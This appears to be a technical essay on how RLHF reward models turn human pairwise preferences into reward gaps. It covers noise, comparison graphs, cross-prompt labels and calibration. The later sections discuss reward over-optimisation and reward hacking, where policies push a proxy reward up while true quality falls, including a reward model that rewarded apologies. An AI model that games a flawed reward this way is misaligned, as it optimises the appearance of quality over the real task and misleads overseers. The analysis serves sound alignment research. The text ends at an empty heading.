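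Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think ordinary RLHF holds up better than the theory suggests because its reward networks underfit. The networks never reach the infinite values that would fit the labels best, which keeps the policy close to its starting point. DPO trains no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. The method they propose, IPO, replaces the log-odds of an answer being chosen with the share of times it is chosen, which can't exceed 1. If two answers were equally likely at the start, a unanimous preference then multiplies the odds of the preferred one by exp(1/(2β)), a finite number that shrinks as the penalty weight β grows.

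Other remedies change the labels or the loss. Zhu and colleagues gradually replace each recorded choice with the reward model's own predicted probability, so that pairs with many comparisons approach their true shares while pairs with few hardly move. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a term to the loss that rules out predicted probabilities of exactly 1. Both are sensible ways to avoid absurd rewards, but the designer's settings still determine the size of the reward gap on a unanimous pair.

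### If the curve is wrong

The logistic curve is a convenience, and other curves turn the same shares into different gaps.

| Curve | Gap at 95% | Gap at 75% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (Bradley–Terry) | 2.94 | 1.10 | 2.68 |
| Normal (Thurstone) | 1.64 | 0.67 | 2.44 |
| Straight line, P = 0.5 + d | 0.45 | 0.25 | 1.80 |
| Logistic, with 10% of choices made at random | infinite | 1.25 | infinite |

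Only the ratios can be compared across curves, because each curve has its own unit. The last row uses Christiano and colleagues' assumption that some choices are random, which caps agreement at 95%. A 95% share therefore implies the strongest possible preference, whereas under the plain formula it implies only a moderately strong one.

More data can in principle distinguish some of these curves. If A beats B 95% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the logistic curve predicts that A beats C 98.3% of the time, and the normal curve predicts 99.0%. A researcher would need about 1,400 labels comparing A with C for that difference to be twice the sampling error.

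Kallus shows that, with enough comparisons, nobody has to assume a curve at all. He supposes only that P is some increasing function of the reward gap, and the same function everywhere. Suppose two sets of gaps both fit the data, so that some increasing function m converts one set into the other. Gaps have to add up along a chain in both sets. If the gap from A to B is u and the gap from B to C is v, then

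m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v)

The only increasing functions that satisfy this for all the relevant u and v are straight lines through zero. The data therefore fix the gaps up to one positive factor, which is enough to choose between models. The proof requires at least three answers to a prompt and comparisons varied enough to supply such chains at nearly every size of gap. A dataset with only one pair per prompt contains no chains.

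Assuming the wrong curve can make learning algorithms perform worse. In experiments from *Sign-SZPO* (2025), simulated preferences followed a straight line while the algorithms assumed a logistic curve. Most of the algorithms did significantly worse, including training a reward model and then running PPO. One method still learned useful behaviour because it got the direction of each difference right, though not the size.

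The Bradley–Terry model can be written with rewards r or with strengths u = exp(r), and no amount of data can show which scale measures the size of a preference, because both versions predict exactly the same choices. With strengths, P = u / (u + u′), so shares of 95% and 75% mean strength ratios of 19 and 3. In the chain above, A, B and C have strengths of 57, 3 and 1, and rewards of 4.04, 1.10 and 0. The step from B to A is 2.68 times the step from C to B in rewards, but 27 times in strengths (54 against 2). Kallus's theorem doesn't settle which scale is right, because its premise is that choices depend on differences in reward, whereas choices between strengths depend on ratios.

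Using the logarithm as the quantity to maximise is a convention. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) calls the preference model's score the reward because earlier work did, says there is "no good reason" to do so, and suggests that penalising bad behaviour more strongly might work better.

### If some prompts are noisier than others

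The positive factor that Kallus's result leaves open is the same for all prompts, so comparisons within prompts would be enough to show that the medication gap is ten times the thank-you gap, even though no labeler compared the two prompts. The gaps are comparable only because of the assumption that the same curve, with the same level of noise, holds on every prompt.

To see how much rests on this, let the noise vary:

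log-odds on prompt x = k(x) · d

Here k(x) is how sharply labelers respond to a difference in worth on that prompt. In the running example, k is 0.294 for the medication question, where the true gap is 10, and 2.94 for the thank-you note, where the true gap is 1. The product of k and the gap is 2.94 in both cases, so the reward model fits the same gap to both. A million more labels on each prompt would determine that product to within about 0.01 but would not reveal the tenfold difference between the true gaps. Separating k(x) from the gap requires another kind of evidence, such as how much people would pay to get the better answer.

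Noise that varies between people is easier to deal with than noise that varies between prompts. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets the noise depend on the labeler's context, which can represent expertise, and estimates it jointly with the reward. This can work because different people can judge the same pair. If the log-odds of choosing one answer over the other are 2.94 among experts and 1.47 among novices, and both groups want the same thing from an answer, then the experts are twice as consistent. The same comparison can't be made between prompts, because each pair of answers belongs to only one prompt.

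Choices don't reveal k(x), so it is hard to say how much it varies among human labelers. Some indirect evidence comes from machine judges. *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge* (2025) had language models compare summaries on several attributes, such as coherence, and found that each attribute needed its own temperature before the stated probabilities matched the observed frequencies. Correcting the temperature stretched or shrank the Bradley–Terry scores without changing the ranking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that one reward score may mean different things for a coding question and a creative-writing prompt, so a single correction fitted to all prompts will miss the difference. Neither source measures people, though it would be surprising if people were more uniform than this.

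### One label per pair

All of this took the shares as given, but with the usual one label per pair, the only possible shares are 0% and 100%.

The reward model makes up for the lack of repeated judgements by treating similar pairs as repetitions of each other. In the simplest version, which Liu and colleagues describe, the language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, its features (4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B), and the reward is a weighted sum of these. The weights are fitted by ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. Suppose 100 people ask for thank-you notes, and for each request one labeler compares a polished note with a plain one. If the polished note wins 95 times and the features register little except polish, the model will give polished notes a reward about 2.94 higher than plain ones, even though no pair had a split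 vote.

Training a network on single labels from many different pairs is a legitimate way to estimate an average. The average loss over many labels is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true share, so the labels do not have to be repeated on the same pair. But the result is a share for a group of pairs that the network can't distinguish, and it may not hold for any of them. If half the pairs are unanimous and the other half are split evenly, a network that can't distinguish the halves will predict 75% and a reward gap of 1.10 for every pair, although the correct gaps are infinite for the unanimous pairs and zero for the others. The pooled gap also doesn't equal the average of the individual gaps. Shares of 99% and 60% imply gaps of 4.60 and 0.41, with a mean of 2.50, while the average share of 79.5% implies a gap of only 1.36.

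Theory gives only a weak guarantee of how finely a network can separate such groups. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* proves that the fitted probabilities approach the true ones if preferences change smoothly with the features, but its error bound shrinks roughly as n^( −s/(s + d) ), where n is the number of comparisons, s measures smoothness and d is here the number of features. With s = 4 and 4,096 features, a thousand times as much data improves the bound by less than 1%. This is a worst case, and real preferences presumably depend on far fewer than 4,096 independent things. Even so, whether the borrowing works has to be checked by experiment.

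In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict the share of judges who would prefer one answer to another. Each model got 50,000 labels, either ten for each of 5,000 pairs or one for each of 50,000 pairs. The single labels led to more accurate predictions. With Gemma-2-9B, the mean squared error in the predicted share was 0.076 for the best single-label version and 0.097 for the ten-label one. The two versions also used different training methods, so spreading the labels over more pairs may not explain all of the improvement. The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas, not from human judges.

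A mean squared error of 0.076 corresponds to a typical miss of 28 percentage points. Error in the test shares, each estimated from ten labels, accounts for at most 0.025 of the 0.076, so the typical miss would still be at least 23 points without it. A true share of 70% might come out as 93%, making the estimated reward gap 2.6 instead of 0.85.

Yet the same model's calibration error, the usual measure, was only 9 points. Calibration error is computed by grouping pairs with similar predictions and comparing those predictions with how often the favoured answer won. Among pairs where the model predicted about 80%, for example, the favoured answer should win about 80% of the time. Errors in opposite directions cancel within a group, so a model that predicts 75% for every pair is perfectly calibrated if half the pairs are unanimous for the favoured answer and half are evenly split.

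Good calibration of a reward model is therefore some evidence about reward gaps, but limited evidence. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, labelers agreed with the preference model trained only on helpfulness comparisons at very close to the rate the logistic formula predicts from the difference between its two scores. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident. The match held for data like the training data but got worse at high scores, which reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* adds that a correction fitted before training goes out of date as the policy's answers change.

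Recent calibration figures often describe models after a correction. *WildReward* (2026) reports a calibration error of 2.76% on a benchmark where one of the two answers counts as the better one, but it first used half of the data to fit a factor and an offset that convert score differences into probabilities. Because the factor rescales the score differences, the low error can't show that they were originally the right size. Being right 80% of the time on questions with a fixed answer is also different from predicting that 80% of people will prefer one answer. Out of concern that two open reward models were overconfident, *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) also recalibrated them before using their probabilities, which brought their predictions closer to the observed frequencies.

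Pairs judged by several people allow a more direct check. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used two datasets of such pairs, MultiPref with four labelers per pair and HelpSteer2 with three to five. Labelers diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Reward models gave these pairs reward gaps similar to those for pairs people agreed on, even when training used every individual label. The gaps should have been much smaller if they tracked the share of people choosing each answer. One model trained to predict HelpSteer2's ratings put the two answers 1.57 points apart where labelers agreed, and 1.34 apart where some strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other.

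The treatment of the labels also affected the estimated gap. Researchers often reduce several labels to a majority vote, which counts a 3–2 split the same as a unanimous one. On MultiPref pairs with high agreement, Zhang and colleagues' Bradley–Terry model gave its favoured answer an average probability of 79% after training on majority votes and 67% after training on all the labels, though the people, pairs and choices were the same. These probabilities correspond to reward gaps of about 1.3 and 0.7.

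*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports a related weakness in one large reward model. The model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.25 with human scores across 500 items, but only 0.11 on the 65% of items with the most disagreement. Part of the drop may occur because disputed answers have similar average scores, which makes them harder to rank.

The share of labelers who prefer one response doesn't have to reflect a gap in reward, even when that share is predicted accurately. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) combines several reward models, each of which simply picks a winner, and weights them so that their combined vote matches the share of labelers. A small group of such models matched the observed shares better than any single one could. A predicted share of 75% means that models with three quarters of the total weight pick the same response, and it doesn't measure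 how much better that response is.

### Asking two more questions

If noise hides the size of a preference, one response is to estimate the noise along with the reward. A Gaussian reward model does this by giving each answer a mean reward r and a standard deviation s, so that people's impressions of the answer follow a normal distribution. The share who prefer y to y′ is then

P = Φ( (r − r′) / √(s² + s′²) )

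where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons alone cannot pin these numbers down. Adding a constant to every mean changes nothing, and neither does multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number. When labelers compare only answers to the same prompt, the multiplier can even differ from prompt to prompt. The medication answers might have means of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 4.3, and the two notes a gap of 1 with standard deviations of 0.43. Both give 95%.

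The repair is to ask about each answer separately, using two fixed standards, or anchors. One might be "is this acceptable?" and the other "is this excellent?". If the standards lie at τ₁ and τ₂ on the reward scale, the share of people who say an answer meets standard k is

q_k = Φ( (r − τ_k) / s )

Let z_k be the point where the normal curve reaches q_k. That gives two equations, r − τ₁ = s · z₁ and r − τ₂ = s · z₂, and subtracting one from the other gives

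s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s · z₁

With the standards at 2 and 8, 96.9% of people say the correct medication answer meets the lower one and 67.9% say it meets the higher one, so z₁ = 1.86 and z₂ = 0.465. The formulas then give s = 4.3 and r = 10. The same calculation gives r = 0 for the dangerous answer, so the gap between the two answers is again 10.

The thank-you notes show a practical limit. Suppose their means are 5.5 and 4.5. Because the standard deviations are small, almost everybody says that both notes meet the lower standard, and almost nobody says that either meets the higher one. The exact probabilities would still determine the means, but no realistic sample could distinguish them from 100% and 0%. The answers do show that both means lie between 2 and 8, so the gap is less than 6. That is enough to distinguish it from the medication gap, which the comparisons could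 not do.

In simulations, Fang and colleagues' model recovered both the means and the variances, while models trained only on comparisons did not. On real data, the Gaussian model without anchors performed about as well as Bradley–Terry, and its means and standard deviations were strongly correlated. Adding anchors weakened that correlation. After training on MultiPref, one of the anchored versions reached 80.4% accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for Bradley–Terry. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the anchored version was slightly less accurate than Bradley–Terry, at 58.2% against 59.3%.

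The gain on RewardBench is weaker evidence for the method than it looks, because no human answered the anchor questions. Fang and colleagues generated the answers by scoring each response with an existing reward model or a language-model judge and dividing the scores at two percentiles. These answers carry information from the scorer about which responses are good, so the better accuracy may not come from separating the mean from the variance.

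With human labelers, the method would also need "acceptable" and "excellent" to be equally far apart on every kind of prompt. If people set the two standards twice as far apart for medical answers as for thank-you notes, and the model uses the same distance for both, the estimated medical gaps will be half as large as they should be.

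## Checking which outputs the comparisons connect

Labelers compare a tiny fraction of the possible pairs of outputs, so most reward gaps must be inferred by adding up the gaps between compared outputs along a chain. If no chain links two outputs, the labels contain no information about the gap between them.

### The comparison graph

The comparison graph, which has a point for each output and a line between any two outputs that somebody compared, shows which score gaps the labels can determine. If the graph is in one piece, choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and every line has unlimited labels, then the comparisons fix every score up to one shared constant. With one output's score set to zero, the score of any other output is the sum of the log-odds along a path to it. If the graph is in several pieces, each piece has its own constant. No amount of data can then rank outputs from different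 pieces, as Bong and Rinaldo (2021) point out in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*.

With a limited number of labels, the scores have a unique best fit only under a stricter condition: however one divides the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. Lester Ford published this condition in 1957, and Hunter (2004) explains it in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*. If nobody compared items across the two groups, there is no basis for rating one group against the other. If one group won every comparison between them, each doubling of all its members' strengths makes the recorded results more probable, so no best fit exists.

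The condition is easier to check if each line is replaced with an arrow from winner to loser. The arrows must form a route from every item to every other item. According to *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022), Ford proved that this is necessary and sufficient for a unique best fit once the constant is set. Three answers meet this condition if A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. A single labeler's ranking never meets it, because all its arrows point from higher-ranked answers to lower-ranked ones.

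Even when the graph is in one piece, the estimated gap between two distant outputs can be imprecise. With 100 labels and a 75% share on each line, the standard error is 0.23 for the gap across one line and 0.69 across a chain of nine. Statisticians measure how well connected a graph is by its algebraic connectivity, or Fiedler value, which is zero for a graph in several pieces and small for one held together by a few lines. Bong and Rinaldo also weight each line by P(1 − P), where P is the share of choices going one way. The weight is 0.25 for an even match and 0.0475 for a 95% share, so the lopsided comparison counts about a fifth as much. They prove that if the connectivity of the weighted graph is at least 2 · log(d) / n, for d items and n comparisons, Ford's condition fails with a probability of at most 2/√d, which is 2% for 10,000 items.

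### Each prompt is an island

The Bradley–Terry model works well for ranking chatbots. Sun and colleagues cite a public leaderboard with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. Preference datasets for reward models typically contain only about N/2 comparisons for N answers, but estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N · log N comparisons.

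The shape of the graph is a bigger problem than the number of comparisons. With 50,000 prompts, two answers to each and one comparison per prompt, the graph has 100,000 points in 50,000 separate pieces. Each piece has a free constant, the prompt offset. Collecting nine answers per prompt makes the pieces larger, and hiring more labelers makes the estimated reward differences within them more precise, but neither connects one piece to another.

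In the running example, no chain of comparisons connects the outputs for the medication question to those for the thank-you note. In both cases 95% of labelers prefer the better answer, so both fitted reward gaps are 2.94.

| Scores | Correct medication answer | Dangerous medication answer | Polished note | Plain note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 2.94 | 0 | 2.94 | 0 |
| Second fit | 2.94 | 0 | 102.94 | 100 |
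| With one cross-prompt comparison | 2.94 | 0 | 1.84 | −1.10 |

The first two rows fit the same-prompt labels equally well. In the first, the correct medication answer ties with the polished note, and in the second it scores far below even the plain note. If labelers also compare the correct medication answer with the polished note, and 75% choose the medication answer, then it must score 1.10 higher than the polished note. This puts the polished note at 1.84 and the plain note at −1.10. A single comparison between the prompts, judged often enough, therefore fixes the second prompt's scores relative to the first's.

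Connecting all 50,000 separate groups of outputs would take at least 49,999 comparisons between groups. A single comparison between two groups also leaves no way to check its result. In the third row, the dangerous medication answer scores 1.10 above the plain note, so the model predicts that 75% of people would choose the medication answer. If labelers made that second comparison and nearly all of them chose the plain note, no single set of Bradley–Terry scores would fit all four shares.

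### Where the levels in a trained reward model come from

A trained reward model scores answers to different prompts on one scale. Labels comparing answers to the same prompt give no information about how high that prompt's answers should score overall, so these levels must come from the network's shared parameters, including whatever the network learned before it was fitted to comparisons.

A reward with two features shows how this happens. Let

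r(x, y) = a · c(x, y) + b · t(x)

where c measures how correct the answer is and t is 1 for medical prompts and 0 for others. The gap between two answers to the same prompt is a times their difference in correctness, and b cancels. Comparisons within prompts therefore determine a but leave b wherever training started it or a penalty on large weights pushed it. The weight a then applies to every prompt, so a prompt whose answers are mostly correct gets a higher average score than one whose answers are mostly wrong. This part of the level may be sensible. The part that comes from b is arbitrary.

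*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* proves that with enough comparisons the fitted reward approaches the true one up to one additive constant, instead of one per prompt. This result treats the reward as a single smooth function of the features. However, its error bound is an average over pairs like those in the data. If each pair compares two outputs for the same prompt, a wrong additive constant for that prompt does not add to the error.

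Experiments suggest that trained models contain both useful and arbitrary levels. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured what share of the variation in scores lies between prompts. On HelpSteer2, the share was 34–64% for six open reward models, three of them trained on pairwise comparisons, and about zero for human ratings of the same answers.

On an older dataset, HelpSteer, people's helpfulness ratings differed between prompts, and the models' levels partly followed those differences. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled answers to 378 prompts and selected the 30% that each model scored highest. For all six models, the selected answers had an average human rating of 3.20 to 3.33 on a 0–4 scale, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then subtracted from each score the model's average score for other, separately generated answers to the same prompt,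 and selected again. The subtraction kept the order within every prompt, but it lowered the average rating of the selected answers by 0.15 to 0.33 points for the three models trained on comparisons. Those models' scores therefore contained some information about levels that their labels did not determine.

Ratings can supply this information directly. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise matched models on human ratings, with and without a loss term that pulls each prompt's average score towards its average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the models with this term selected answers rated 0.118 points higher, but their accuracy within prompts was lower, at 75.3% against 76.1%. Selecting by held-out accuracy would therefore have favoured the models with the worse levels.

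### Measuring how well the comparisons cover a test

Since a reward model shares parameters across prompts, a comparison on one prompt also affects the gaps on others. The plain comparison graph doesn't show this. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, propose a measure of connectivity that does:

λ = min over f, g of E_data[ (Δf − Δg)² ] / Var_test( f − g )

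Here f and g are any two reward functions that the network could represent, and Δf and Δg are the gaps they assign to a pair. The numerator is the average squared difference between Δf and Δg over the pairs that labelers compared. The denominator is how much f − g varies among the answers the test might use for a prompt, averaged over prompts. The minimum gives the worst case, where f and g differ least on the compared pairs relative to how much they differ in the test. If λ is zero, two reward functions can assign the same gaps to the compared pairs and still differ in ways that matter in the test.

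In the simplest case, with one prompt, m answers and a free score for each, λ is m times the Fiedler value of the comparison graph. Four answers to one prompt give these values, if the comparisons are spread evenly over the lines:

| Which pairs of the four answers labelers compare | λ |
|---|---|
| Two separate pairs | 0 |
| A chain, A–B–C–D | 0.78 |
| One answer against each of the others | 1.33 |
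| All six pairs | 2.67 |

The measure also enters a bound on the error of the fitted reward. If labelers follow the Bradley–Terry model and the network can represent the true reward r*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the fitted reward r̂ satisfies

E_test[ (Δr̂ − Δr*)² ] ≤ (C / λ) · ( K + M · √( log(2/δ) / n ) ) / c

Here n is the number of comparisons, K measures how flexible the class of reward functions is, C is a constant, and M and c depend on the largest reward allowed. The average squared error in the gaps can be large because there are few comparisons or because they cover the test poorly, and halving λ doubles the bound. Allowing larger rewards also weakens the bound. Letting rewards range from −2 to 2 instead of −1 to 1 makes c about six times smaller, because labelers' choices become nearly unanimous.

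Pukdee and colleagues' measure, λ, shows how well the comparisons cover differences between outputs for the same prompt. It does not detect islands, which are groups of outputs that no comparison connects to the rest. λ uses the variance within each prompt, which cancels the prompt offsets, so it can be high even when a dataset has no cross-prompt comparisons.

In simulations with a known reward, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Good accuracy also requires the true gaps in reward to be large enough that a moderate error doesn't reverse the order.

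Pukdee and colleagues then tried the measure on four real preference datasets. For each dataset, they used 10,000 pairs to fit a reward, a weighted sum of the features from a frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model. They tested all four rewards on pairs that another reward model had relabeled from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions.

| Training data | Average reward gap | Connectivity to the test (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
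|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, and both have low connectivity to a test on general instructions. SHP has smaller gaps than either but much higher connectivity, and it gives better accuracy. UltraFeedback has less connectivity than SHP but larger gaps, and it gives the best accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that good accuracy requires both high connectivity and large gaps.

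The numbers fit that conclusion, but four datasets can't establish it. The datasets also differ in who labeled them and what the labelers were looking for, and a reward model supplied the correct answers for the test. HH-RLHF has almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF and slightly larger gaps, yet slightly lower accuracy. Taken literally, the bound implies that PKU-SafeRLHF would need about 300 times as many comparisons as SHP for the same guarantee, but their accuracies differed by 3.6 points.

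The absolute values are also hard to interpret. By definition, λ is 1 when training and test pairs come from the same distribution, but UltraFeedback's λ against its own test set is only 0.0009. This is probably because the measure depends on the worst of thousands of directions in feature space, and 10,000 pairs are too few to estimate it well. For now, the measure is better suited to identifying datasets that cover a test badly than to predicting accuracy.

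### Comparing answers to different prompts

Sun and colleagues tested what happens when comparisons cross prompts. They did more than 12,000 runs with six language models and Anthropic's two datasets of helpful and harmless dialogue. They used existing reward models to simulate labelers, who made errors more often when two answers had similar scores. The simulated labeler compared two answers to the same prompt in the standard condition, and two randomly chosen answers, each with its prompt, in the cross-prompt condition. To evaluate each fitted reward model, they had it pick the best of 500 answers and looked up the score the simulated labeler gave that answer.

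With 40,000 comparisons, the cross-prompt condition gave substantially better picks. To find out why, Sun and colleagues scored ten answers to each prompt and made two more datasets. In the first, each same-prompt pair consisted of the two middle-ranked answers. Reward models trained on these pairs often failed to improve the picks, and cross-prompt comparisons helped a great deal. In the second, each same-prompt pair consisted of the best and worst answers, and crossing prompts helped less. Randomly chosen same-prompt pairs had score differences about as small as those of the middle-ranked pairs, so the first case is probably more common in practice.

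Cross-prompt pairs helped because their reward gaps were larger. If labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the better answer is chosen 55% of the time when the gap is 0.2 and 88% of the time when it is 2. Because the network uses the same parameters for every prompt, what it learned from these clearer choices also improved its comparisons within a prompt. Better estimates of the prompt offsets cannot explain the benefit, because offsets do not affect which of 500 answers to a prompt scores highest. For the same reason, the test could not show whether those estimates also improved.

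A simulated labeler also can't show how people would compare answers to different prompts. A reward model gives every answer a score, so it can be used to rank a medication answer against a thank-you note, and its choices always fit a single scale. A person might find the question meaningless, choose the answer to the more important prompt, or choose the answer that is better for its kind, and different people might do different things. If the simulated labeler was trained on same-prompt comparisons, as most reward models are, then human judgements didn't determine how its scores compare across prompts either.

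*Reviving The Classics* (2025) states that cross-prompt labels assume people's choices depend on a single numerical reward covering all prompts. This is plausible for two prompts that differ only by a synonym, since the same answers would be helpful for both. For unrelated prompts, the reward may change so abruptly that learning it for one is little help in predicting it for the other. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people compared clips that began from different situations but showed the same task.

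### Answers that no comparison reaches

The outputs discussed so far were at least similar to ones that labelers had seen. Training against the reward model moves the policy towards unfamiliar outputs, because training reinforces whatever the reward model scores highly.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the danger with three possible outputs. The starting model produces them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time, and their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward is 0.6 times the true quality plus 0.4 times a spurious score, for example for confident phrasing. If the spurious score is 0 for the two common outputs and 1 for the rare one, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty then gives:

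| Policy | Share of the rare output | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| β = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The learned reward rises all the way down the table, while the true quality first improves and then collapses. Held-out accuracy does little to reveal this problem. The learned reward correctly ranks 92% of pairs of different outputs drawn from the starting model, because few of those pairs include the rare output. Liu and colleagues make the general point that a reward model must also be reliable on the outputs that optimisation will reach.

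Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published an early measurement of this effect in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because asking people to judge a policy throughout its training would be expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy models to imitate it, as Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama explain in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward peaked and then fell. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, adds that the gap between the two grew predictably with the strength of optimisation, and that later work found the pattern across alignment methods and model sizes.

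The problem persists in more recent work. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a policy trained on medical questions. The policy's gold score on an outside benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 but had fallen by step 600, even though the proxy score had climbed to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. Both runs used rubrics as the reward, so the pattern is not confined to rewards fitted to comparisons. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives an example of a fitted reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

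More labels of the same kind may not be enough to prevent this. Ackermann and colleagues assume that the reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, so its best fit is a compromise that depends on which answers are common in the data. Similarly, when a straight line is fitted to part of a curve, more points from that part fix the line more precisely but don't make it follow the curve elsewhere. Even with unlimited comparisons of the initial policy's answers, the fitted reward is the best available for those answers but generally not for the ones the policy writes later. In a small simulation by Ackermann and colleagues, the reward model ranked the initial policy's answers accurately, but its accuracy dropped quickly once the policy changed.

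### Extending the comparisons or limiting the policy

The most direct remedy is to have people compare the policy's new answers and refit the reward model. This adds points and lines to the comparison graph for the kinds of answers the policy now gives. If apologies have become common, labelers will see many of them and can mark the pointless ones down. Ackermann and colleagues note that collecting new comparisons is slow and costly, and it has to be repeated because training against the new reward changes the policy again.

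They propose reweighting the old comparisons instead. Each pair gets the weight

w = π_new(y_w|x) · π_new(y_l|x) / ( π_old(y_w|x) · π_old(y_l|x) )

so a pair counts for more if the current policy is more likely to write its two answers than the starting model was. They refit the reward model with these weights, continue training, and repeat. On a summarisation task with a model of one billion parameters, the share of summaries that a gold reward model preferred to reference summaries rose from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%. There was also an improvement when GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the labels and the final verdicts, from 57.0% to 70.4%.

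It's not clear how much of this comes from the reweighting, because the method also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% after one refit and 71.7% after two. To keep the weights stable, Ackermann and colleagues also raised them to the power 0.001, so a pair that has become a million times more likely counts only 1.4% more. Reweighting also can't add comparisons of a new kind of answer if the old data contain none.

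Engineers use ensembles to try to detect unfamiliar answers, training several reward models on the same comparisons with different random starting points. The models should agree where the data determine the gaps, and the engineer lowers the policy's reward where they disagree. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes this as one practical way to reduce over-optimisation.

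Prompt offsets complicate the calculation because they can differ arbitrarily between members of an ensemble. Suppose one model scores two answers 3 and 0 and another scores them 101 and 103. Taking the minimum score for each answer ignores the second model, although the two models disagree about which answer is better. Subtracting each model's score for a common reference answer avoids this. A deeper problem is that the members can all be wrong together. If apologetic answers happened to win in the training data, every member will have learned to reward apologies, and their agreement will look like confidence. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues wrote in the title of a 2024 paper that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

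Using the ensemble's lowest score is one form of pessimism, which means training on a cautious estimate of the reward instead of the best guess. The KL penalty has a similar effect without estimating uncertainty. Ackermann and colleagues found that tuning the penalty's strength improved ordinary PPO, but their own method still performed better.

A cautious method can miss good answers, because an unfamiliar answer may be better than anything in the data, and the existing comparisons can't show whether it is. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that pessimistic methods can become too conservative. In its benchmark, a standard method that optimises for the worst plausible case reached a lower peak gold reward than PPO without that protection.

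## Weighing one prompt against another

A reward model can rank the answers to every prompt correctly and still score the worse model higher overall. Suppose users send the medication question and three requests for thank-you notes. Model A answers the medication question correctly and writes three plain notes. Model B gives the dangerous answer and writes three polished notes. As before, the true gap is 10 on the medication question and 1 on each note, and for each prompt, 95% of labelers pick the better answer.

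| | A's advantage on the medication question | B's advantage on the three notes | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted gaps | 2.94 | 8.83 | B |
| True gaps | 10 | 3 | A |

The fitted reward makes a correct medication answer worth one polished note, when it is really worth ten.

### Why a model has to give something up

The mistake would be harmless if the engineer could train a model that gets the medication right and also writes polished notes. The KL penalty is one obstacle. Suppose the starting model gives the better answer half the time on each of the four prompts, and training may move it by a total KL divergence of 0.77. Making the model certain of the better answer on just one prompt would use up 0.69 of that. The best way to spend the allowance depends on the gaps:

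| Gaps used in training | Correct medication answer | Polished note | Gain in true reward over the four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted (2.94 on every prompt) | 80% | 80% | 3.9 |
| True (10 and 1) | 99.6% | 63% | 5.4 |

Training with the true gaps puts most of the change into the medication question and gains over a third more than training with equal gaps, which spreads the change evenly.

The network's limited capacity is another obstacle. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) describe post-training as choosing which strategies from pretraining a model should use on which prompts. They cite findings that reinforcement learning on a single example can work well, and that reasoning behaviours already exist in models before post-training. A model can't keep a separate strategy for every prompt, and the right strategy can't always be identified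 from the prompt. For example, it may be unclear at the outset whether a maths problem calls for repeated checking or a quick, clean solution. A habit that improves performance on some problems therefore worsens it on others.

### Two prompts are enough

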